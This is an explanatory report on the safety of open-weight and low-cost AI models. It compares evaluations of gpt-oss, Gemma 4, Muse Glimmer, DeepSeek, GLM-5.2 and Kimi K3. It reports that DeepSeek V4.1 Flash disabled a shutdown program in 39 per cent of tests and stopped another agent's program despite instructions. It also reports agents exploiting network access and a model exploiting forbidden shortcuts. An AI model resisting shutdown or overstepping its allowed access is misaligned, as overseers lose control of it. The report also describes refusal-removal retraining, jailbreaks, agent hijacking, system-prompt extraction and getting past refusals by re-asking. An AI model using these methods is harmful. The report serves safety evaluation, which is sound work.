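OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biology, out of the training text for gpt-oss, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved several biology datasets, according to its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Once trained to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had added little safety. Removing the most hazardous documents may have helped more, since the researchers say an attacker who restored them might make the model more dangerous.

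OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, using the same methods as for its hosted models at the time. It did not train the model's chain of thought to look harmless, because that can teach a model to hide its intentions. A company that runs gpt-oss can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But the raw reasoning can contain material that breaks OpenAI's content rules, so OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

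Whoever runs the model decides whether to monitor its use, ban accounts or install updates. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers and companies will need extra safeguards to match the protection around OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems that use gpt-oss and decide how to keep them safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes safeguards of this kind as "largely absent" for open-weight models.

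OpenAI could publish a corrected gpt-oss, but the old files would keep working. A flaw found in 2027 will remain in every 2025 copy that its owner hasn't replaced.

### How well do the trained safeguards work?

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with two of its hosted models. Scores are the share of acceptable results, and a dash means OpenAI gave no figure. The first row is a simple average of OpenAI's eleven categories.

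| Test, August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests, average | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Difficult requests about violent wrongdoing | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 | 0.633 |
| Difficult requests about non-violent wrongdoing | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.573 |
| Known jailbreaks, violence | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.991 | – |
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.980 | – |
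| Keeping the system prompt secret | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 | – |
| Obeying the system prompt when a user contradicts it | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 | – |
| Protecting a phrase for the developer | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 | – |

As published, gpt-oss refuses harmful requests about as well as o4-mini, and on average slightly better. It is much worse than o4-mini at following the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a host's instructions override the developer's and the developer's override the user's. When users tried to extract the system prompt, gpt-oss-120b revealed it in 16.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent for o4-mini.

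This weakness matters because the system prompt is the simplest tool a company has for setting limits on gpt-oss. A school could write "discuss only homework" into it, but pupils would find it easier to talk gpt-oss out of the rule than o4-mini. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and points out that developers can train the model further to resist the attacks they encounter, which a large company can do but a school probably can't.

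The high jailbreak scores are also less reassuring than they look, because OpenAI tested with known jailbreaks. Most of the biology attacks in OpenAI's September 2026 test succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could train its next models to resist them. Copies of gpt-oss don't improve unless their owners retrain them.

Ordinary users are more likely to get false answers. When answering questions about people without web access, gpt-oss-120b was wrong 49 per cent of the time and gpt-oss-20b 53 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for o4-mini.

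### A filter for people who want one

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two classifiers built on gpt-oss that can replace part of the missing monitoring. A developer writes a policy, such as a forum's rules on harassment, and the model labels users' messages, another model's answers or whole conversations according to it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model reads the policy each time it classifies something, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model. The developer can also read the model's reasoning to see why it chose a label.

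The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard got 46.3 per cent of cases right on OpenAI's internal test, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The test involves several policies at once, and the scores may be low because a model has to get all of them right to score a point. If so, a model that labels each of five policies correctly 86 per cent of the time, independently, would score only 47 per cent (0.86^5). The result shows that gpt-oss-safeguard is competitive with a much larger model, but doesn't measure how many harmful messages it would miss.

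Maginative reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples do better than gpt-oss-safeguard on complex tasks. Small companies rarely have that many examples, so gpt-oss-safeguard is most useful to developers who are starting without any or whose rules change often.

TechInformed notes that running costs can also make it impractical to leave the filter on all the time. The smaller version needs as much memory as gpt-oss-20b itself, so a laptop that can barely run gpt-oss-20b has no room for the filter. A company that hosts gpt-oss could reduce the cost by copying OpenAI's two-stage design.

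gpt-oss-safeguard can protect the customers of a company that chooses to run it. It does nothing about a person who downloads gpt-oss in order to misuse it, because that person won't install the filter.

### Altered copies

Wallace and colleagues point out that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and smaller models distilled from it. The search company Perplexity mainly wanted its version of R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, while other versions drop refusals more generally. Uncensored versions of gpt-oss very likely exist too, since its licence allows anyone to modify the model and share the result.

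The difficulty of removing a model's refusals matters less once someone shares an altered copy, because everyone else can download it instead of doing the work themselves. People with no harmful intentions, such as security researchers and writers of dark fiction, also want these copies, so demand for them is unlikely to disappear.

OpenAI's refusal scores therefore apply only to gpt-oss as published. In an altered copy, the safeguards block almost nothing, and the risk depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how much it can help them. OpenAI focused on measuring how much the model can help.

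### The worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to how a retrained version would behave. The researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves, first to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They didn't publish the resulting models.

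The imagined attacker has expertise in machine learning, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The budget alone wouldn't rule out building one, since the original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour, though research and failed runs would add to the cost. The assumption that the attacker can't build such a model makes most sense for a group that is short of know-how and data. A wealthy government could train its own model, so it would gain less from gpt-oss.

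Removing the refusals worked. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities.

In biology, the researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's o3 that doesn't refuse and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It answered long written questions about biological threats well, but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

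The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The retrained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level exercises. No model completed any of the simulated attacks on a whole network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which more training on hacking didn't fix.

Retrying could help an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimate the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them. They think this many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be practical for a well-funded group searching a private copy of software for flaws.

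OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so a model no more capable than o3 should be below High too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reached that conclusion for both biology and hacking. The reasoning is convincing for hacking, where all the models were far from the threshold. The margin in biology was smaller, and by July 2025, three months after releasing o3, OpenAI was treating another product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

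The study could also have underestimated the danger. The researchers had fairly little specialised training data and gave the models simple tools. They say that a better setup might make gpt-oss perform better. Most of the tests measure harmless skills that resemble steps in an attack, because nobody can safely test the attack itself.

### What did outsiders check?

SecureBio, a non-profit, ran biology tests on gpt-oss for OpenAI. Averaged over four automated tests, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

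METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also reviewed the study's method. They read a draft and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. OpenAI added a test of laboratory problem-solving that couldn't have been in the models' training data, updated an old virology test and explained its assumptions about attackers with few resources.

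OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations:

- **Use stronger scaffolding in all the tests.** Scaffolding is software that helps a model work, for example by choosing the best of several answers. OpenAI had tried this on some of the tests and expected little more from the rest.
- **Drop one of the laboratory tests from the criteria for High**, because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a large gap.
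- **Measure how far an open model could fill in where a hosted model refuses.** OpenAI replied that its hosted models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of these tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

OpenAI's third reply is correct about the tests, but the recommendation raises a more important issue, which is that a weaker model can still add risk if it answers the few questions a stronger hosted model refuses. Comparing average scores doesn't measure that risk.

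The review was more than many releases get, but it was brief, and OpenAI chose the reviewers. But because the weights are open, any researcher can download gpt-oss and repeat the tests without permission. Other developers now compare their own models with it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam with 12 open models, including gpt-oss-120b.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already get. Marginal risk is the extra danger that a release creates. If B is the ability of the best open model already available and G the ability of the new one, a simple version of the argument puts the extra danger at

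max(0, G − B).

A new model that is no better than existing ones adds no risk on this measure, however dangerous it is. Withholding it wouldn't stop attackers, who would use an older model, and would deprive everyone else of a useful tool. OpenAI relied on this comparison more than in earlier releases because it can't intervene once the weights are public.

The evidence mostly supports OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. However, both the original and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models on a new test, which was based on procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and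 that aren't available online. The researchers accept that the release may have added a small amount of risk in biology.

The result also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the retrained gpt-oss scored higher in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and gpt-oss no longer stood out once they were included. By this measure, a competitor's release can make a model safer to publish even though the model itself hasn't changed.

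Small increases in risk can add up over several releases. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test, a score of 50 is dangerous, and developers consider a gain of two points negligible. Five releases later, the best open model scores 50, and each of the five developers can truthfully say its model added almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

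The formula also leaves out how easy a model is to use, as the researchers note. DeepSeek R1 has several times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single data-centre chip. Even if the two were equally capable, more people could run gpt-oss-120b.

Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable argument for a single release if the developer also sets a limit that doesn't change with what competitors release. OpenAI's High threshold was such a limit, and gpt-oss stayed below it. An open model as capable as GPT-6 Luna would reach it, and most of the safeguards OpenAI relies on at that level work only on a hosted model. This may be another reason OpenAI hasn't published a successor to gpt-oss.

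Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. They suggested research into models that resist harmful retraining, and more spending on society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

### What did Google test before releasing Gemma 4?

Google DeepMind tested its open Gemma 4 models without any safety filters, which is how many people will run them. The company claims in its model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as the hosted Gemini models. The card lists tests for child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google reports "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no failure rates, so readers can't compare the results with OpenAI's.

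These tests measure how the model behaves as published, so they are a good guide for a company that wants to use Gemma 4 in a chatbot, but they don't measure what an attacker could do by retraining it. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) adds that Google kept to the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. For a hosted model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. An open model needs an additional evaluation beyond those used for a hosted model, because Google can't add safeguards after releasing the weights.

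### What did Meta test before releasing Muse Glimmer?

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from the larger Muse Spark. Muse Glimmer doesn't count as frontier AI under Meta's safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still assessed it for severe risks as a precaution, according to the model card (reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*).

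Meta tested the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry directly. Kimi K3, in the last column, is a larger open model that Meta included for context.

| Biology test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Virology problems | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| Laboratory protocols | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% |

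Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower". It argues partly that Muse Glimmer adds little risk beyond that of existing models, because it is about as capable as others of its size and less capable than larger open ones. The scores support this comparison, although Muse Glimmer, which runs on a home computer, comes within two points of Kimi K3 on laboratory protocols.

For hacking and loss of control, Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's rating from the one Muse Spark 1.0 had already received. This inference is usually sound for a smaller model, and OpenAI's study suggests that retraining adds little to hacking ability. But the card doesn't describe testing a retrained Muse Glimmer in any area.

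Meta's tests of common uses, such as chatbots, were also less demanding than Google's in one respect, because Meta tested Muse Glimmer with filters on its input and output. Meta recommends that developers add such protection themselves, but a user who runs only the model may get worse results than Meta did.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report, describes how Meta trained the model to ignore hidden instructions, refuse harmful tasks and avoid sharing private information unnecessarily. On a prompt-injection test, attacks still succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25.6 per cent for Gemma 4. Muse Glimmer also did worse on a privacy test, with a violation rate of 26.4 per cent against Gemma 4's 12.1 per cent. Both weaknesses matter because Meta designed the model to handle people's email and calendars.

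The virology scores show how much open models have improved since August 2025. All three models in the table exceed OpenAI's 31 per cent indicator for a High rating on what appears to be the same test, and Kimi K3 scores nearly as high as GPT-6 Luna. The companies may have run the test differently, and OpenAI considers several tests before it rates a model. Even so, Meta's comparison may use a baseline that OpenAI would consider dangerous.

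In August, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its more powerful model, within weeks. Meta had justified releasing Muse Glimmer by pointing out that it is weaker than Muse Spark, but it couldn't use that argument for Muse Spark 1.2.

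## Are users safer than with a low-cost rival?

A customer who chooses Luna over DeepSeek probably gets better protection, although most of the direct evidence is about larger American models. In US government tests in 2025, DeepSeek's models followed attackers' hidden instructions and answered malicious requests far more often than American models did. Some Chinese models have since become much harder to hijack, but they still help with hacking tasks that at least one hosted American model refuses. Even if every customer drawn away from a rival is safer, cheap models can increase harm overall, because people also use them for new work and in place of safer flagship models.

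The difference depends on how the customer would have run the rival's model. DeepSeek or a cloud company may put filters around a hosted version, whereas a company that downloads the weights starts with only the model's trained refusals. But that company also keeps its data on its own machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists this among the benefits of open models. A hospital that worries mainly about patient records may therefore be safer with Qwen on its own servers than with Luna.

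### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit within the US standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were the flagships GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the cheaper GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

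One CAISI test measured agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against an agent working for a user. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reports that CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks such as handling email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed the hidden instructions 12 times as often on average as agents built on US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. NIST's summary gives only the ratio, but DeepSeek's rate can't have exceeded 100 per cent, so the US average was at most about 8 per cent.

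CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. The gap is large, but the test used a single technique that American labs may have trained their models to resist.

These results don't show how well the cheap and open American models did. NIST's summary groups the US models together, and its hijacking figure covers only "frontier" ones, which may not include GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5 to 12 per cent for the US models on the jailbreak test. If the two smaller models took that test, they resisted the jailbreak about as well as the flagships. CAISI could only reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 as hosted services, so some of their resistance may have come from protections around the model.

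GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average across 13 tests, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). By the following spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek later cut V4 Pro's price by 75 per cent. If every part of the bill fell by that much, V4 Pro would have been cheaper on all seven tests, costing at most about 35 per cent as much as GPT-5.4 mini (1.41 × 0.25 ≈ 0.35). A customer in mid-2026 therefore had a stronger financial reason to choose DeepSeek than CAISI's first report suggested.

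CAISI also tested for political bias and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. This matters much more for a school or a newsroom than for a company that sorts invoices. The bias can also depend on language. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

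The Kimi evaluation lists gpt-oss separately, though only for capability. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CVE-Bench | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Hacking: Cybench | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Science: GPQA | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |

gpt-oss was better at hacking than V3.1, although it was worse at ordinary programming and science. An attacker who removed the refusals from both models would probably have preferred gpt-oss. Its American origin may protect a company from censorship, and perhaps from hijacking, but it doesn't protect anyone from that attacker.

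### How far can readers trust CAISI?

CAISI's parent department wants American AI to win. The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, who has a stake too as a developer of open-source AI, calls the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* and points out that there is no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. His objection is a good answer to Lutnick's rhetoric, but it doesn't refute the main findings, because an attacker can hijack a model that readily follows malicious instructions even if it contains no hidden code.

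CAISI was more cautious than Lutnick. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that CAISI wrote that its measurements had known methodological limitations and that it wasn't asserting the superiority of any model. Its later work also adds to its credibility, because it published results that favoured Chinese models, including DeepSeek's lower costs. Political pressure on the unit remains a concern, since a letter from Senator Budd's office (June 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined it in.

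Outsiders can check part of CAISI's evaluation by downloading DeepSeek's weights and running AgentDojo on them, but they can't repeat the tests CAISI keeps private.

### Have the rivals become harder to hijack?

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI tested it with a new private benchmark that simulates an office with emails, calendars and documents. For each combination of four malicious goals and three places to hide the instructions, the testers picked whichever of 31 publicly known attacks had worked best in a trial run. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

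CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious goal and one hiding place, with five runs, so the ranking is tentative. It is still a more useful guide than the public attacks, which a developer can find and train against. A business that chooses an American model gains much less protection if its alternative was GLM-5.2 than if it was DeepSeek R1.

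DeepSeek has also improved, though it isn't clear how much better it resists hijacking. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests, including ones involving blackmail or dangerous tools. But when the model was warned that a program was about to shut it down, it disabled the program in 39 per cent of tests. The figure fell to 2 per cent when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere.

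The 2 per cent result suggests that one sentence in the system prompt removes most of the shutdown problem, at least in that scenario. Fangcun tested V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public service and says the company gave it no money, free computing or special access. Fangcun also warns that the model often seemed to recognise the tests. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

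V4.1 Flash is the closest model to GPT-6 Luna in price, so customers would most want to compare these results with Luna's. But OpenAI's own tests of Luna used different scenarios, which alone could explain any difference in the results.

### Help with hacking and biology

Hijacking mainly harms the customer, whereas a model that helps with an attack harms other people. Here the rivals have improved less.

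CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 clearly malicious requests, such as building an attack program or evading defences. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten technical tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, without malicious wording, and it refused none. Ten tasks are too few to prove that it never refuses such work, because a model that refused 26 per cent of the time would still refuse none of the ten about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). But the results suggest that GLM-5.2 responds more to how a request is worded than to what the work could do.

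SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, found much the same. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, and none of its biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Security researchers doing legitimate work would meet the same refusals.

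GLM-5.2 answered fewer of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American models. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for comparison.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Moonshot AI's next large model. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Judging by OpenAI's ranking of its own models, Luna would probably have completed it in two or fewer. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it access.

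UK AISI had little trouble getting DeepSeek V4 Pro to do hacking tasks either. The model occasionally refused, mainly when a task required it to work out how a program functions from its compiled code, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. UK AISI has a security mandate and works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though it has also published unwelcome findings about their models. It says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them.

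In its GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested the American models with all their public protections switched on, including classifiers, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers with none added. This suits a company deciding between a hosted American model and a Chinese model on its own machines, but not somebody who would have used Z.ai's own service, which may have filters that CAISI didn't test. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from refusal training and how much from classifiers. The American models in the safeguard tests were Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results apply to Luna or Haiku only as far as those models share the larger ones' protections.

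Ubicloud, a cloud company that stands to gain when customers run open models, compared four models on well-known safety tests. Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open model from Nvidia, scored within 1.4 points of a Claude model. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9 against Nemotron's 93.6. The gap between DeepSeek and Kimi, both Chinese, was larger than the gap between Kimi and either American model. But Ubicloud found that the tests had become too easy to show differences among the better models. Three of the four refused 96 to 99 per cent of one set of harmful prompts and resisted every jailbreak in a ready-made set. CAISI's tests are private, which makes them harder to prepare for, and in those GLM-5.2 was more robust than Kimi K2.6.

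### What can a customer find out?

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine had results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities in hacking, biology and loss of control.

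The low figure partly reflects a strict method. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis didn't count a main model's results towards its smaller versions. It also included 116 research models along with commercial ones. SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American labs, which also rely on larger models' results for their small models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and nano would have failed the launch-day test. A lab may also test a model without publishing the results. DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks and has internal systems for managing risk. But a customer can't use that statement to compare V4.1 Flash with Luna, whose system card at least reports how often it destroyed other people's data in a test.

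Chinese authorities have begun to describe the same dangers as Western labs. The version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework published on 14 September 2026 warns of models that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide their abilities. According to SemiAnalysis, it sets no mandatory requirements based on a model's capability. China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, so they may protect someone who uses a Chinese chatbot in China but do little for a company abroad that downloads the weights.

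Disclosure of incidents is weak too. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, by Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, reviews cases of misbehaving AI agents reported in Chinese labs' technical papers. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed internal systems, but no break-ins at outside organisations like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026. Colville notes that neither China nor the United States generally requires developers to disclose such incidents publicly. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said future findings would appear in state databases. Fewer reported incidents are therefore poor evidence that Chinese labs' agents are safer.

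### Do cheap tiers reduce harm overall?

Suppose the cheap tier causes c harmful outcomes per million uses, the rival r and the flagship f. Let D be the number of uses, in millions, that the cheap tier diverts from the rival, S the number that customers shift down from the flagship, and N the number that are new. The change in harmful outcomes is

D·(c − r) + S·(c − f) + N·c.

With invented values c = 4, r = 10, f = 3, D = 1, S = 2 and N = 1, this gives

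1 × (4 − 10) + 2 × (4 − 3) + 1 × 4 = −6 + 2 + 4 = 0.

Diverting a million uses from the rival prevents six harmful outcomes, while downshifting to a cheaper model adds two and new use adds four. Small changes in the assumptions can make the net result either more harm or less.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The cheap tier becomes as safe as the flagship (c = 3) | −4 |
| The rival improves (r = 6) | +4 |
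| Diverted use doubles (D = 2) | −6 |
| Nobody downshifts (S = 0) | −2 |
| New use doubles (N = 2) | +4 |
| Nearly all use is new (D = 0.2, S = 0.2, N = 3.6) | +13.4 |

Setting the formula to zero and solving for c gives the harm rate at which the cheap tier breaks even:

c = (D·r + S·f) / (D + S + N).

The baseline is the average harm rate of whatever people would have used instead, with use that would not otherwise have happened counted as zero. A safer rival lowers that average, so the safety improvements in GLM-5.2 and V4.1 Flash make it harder for an American cheap tier to reduce harm by taking customers from those models.

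The last row of the table may be the most realistic, because in the OpenRouter data cheap models mostly attracted new work at launch and took little visible use from rivals or flagships. In that case, the total rises almost regardless of how dangerous DeepSeek is. This doesn't necessarily count against cheap models, because the formula leaves out benefits. It also assumes that new work caused no harm before a model did it. If employees used to do the work and made two harmful mistakes per million tasks, the last term of the original example becomes N·(c − 2), and the result falls from zero to −2.

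In OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to exploit a forbidden shortcut three times as often as Luna. A customer who switches from Sol to Luna may therefore be safer from that kind of harm, which would reverse the sign of the formula's flagship term. The formula works best for one kind of harm at a time, because adding different kinds together counts a wrong medical answer and a stolen password as equally harmful.

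CAISI's ratios don't translate directly into r and c, because a hijacking test measures what happens after somebody attacks, and most uses involve no attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers plant instructions in 50 of every million uses, and that they succeed 12 per cent of the time against the rival and 1 per cent against the cheap tier. Hijacking then causes 6 harmful outcomes per million uses for the rival and 0.5 for the cheap tier. If other failures add 4 and 3.5, the totals are 10 and 4, so a twelvefold difference in the test becomes a two-and-a-half-fold difference in harmful outcomes. For a company whose model never reads outside data, only the other failures remain, and the two totals are nearly equal.

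To replace the invented values, a researcher would need to record real failures on both models for the same kind of work. A cloud company that hosts DeepSeek and also sells a cheap American model would be best placed to do this, since it could apply the same definition of harm to both.

### Why the average doesn't work for determined attackers

The formula assumes that harmful outcomes rise and fall with the number of uses. That is reasonable for false answers and accidental data loss, but not for serious harm that a small group of people set out to cause, because they choose whichever model suits them best.

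Suppose 100 attackers each have a 5 per cent chance of success with an unprotected rival and a 1 per cent chance with Luna. If all of them choose the rival, we would expect five successful attacks. If OpenAI then won a hundred million email-sorting jobs from DeepSeek, the expected number would still be five, because those customers were not going to attack anyone and the attackers can still download the rival's weights.

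Rare disasters can also dominate an average. If one use in ten billion led to an attack as bad as a million ordinary harmful outcomes, such attacks would add the equivalent of 100 ordinary harmful outcomes per million uses (0.0001 × 1,000,000), compared with the 4 or 10 in the example. No test with a few hundred prompts could measure such a small probability, and a small error in estimating it would determine the result.

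Low prices add to the risk because attackers can afford more attempts. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about a forty-fifth as much. Hall (2026) argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

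Hosted safeguards mainly delay determined attackers. UK AISI found that the best open models in the summer of 2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can use that time to fix software before attackers get similar abilities without restrictions.

Cheap tiers may provide no such delay. CAISI scored GPT-5.4 mini at 749 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 for overall capability, a difference within the margin of error, and estimated that each solved 32 per cent of a set of difficult hacking exercises. Anyone OpenAI blocked from GPT-5.4 mini could download DeepSeek V4 Pro instead. Safeguards on a cheap tier are therefore most useful against people who won't go to that trouble, such as a teenager who types a dangerous question into a free chat window.

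The trade-off is different for an American open-weight release, which could make some users safer but also help attackers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) complains in a joint report that the United States has no competitive open model at the price and performance customers want, and compares the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's network equipment. The report is political, but companies that must run a model themselves do have few strong American options. A better gpt-oss could expose them to less censorship, and perhaps less hijacking, than a Chinese model. But if it were also better at hacking than Kimi K3, attackers would have that ability the day it was released.
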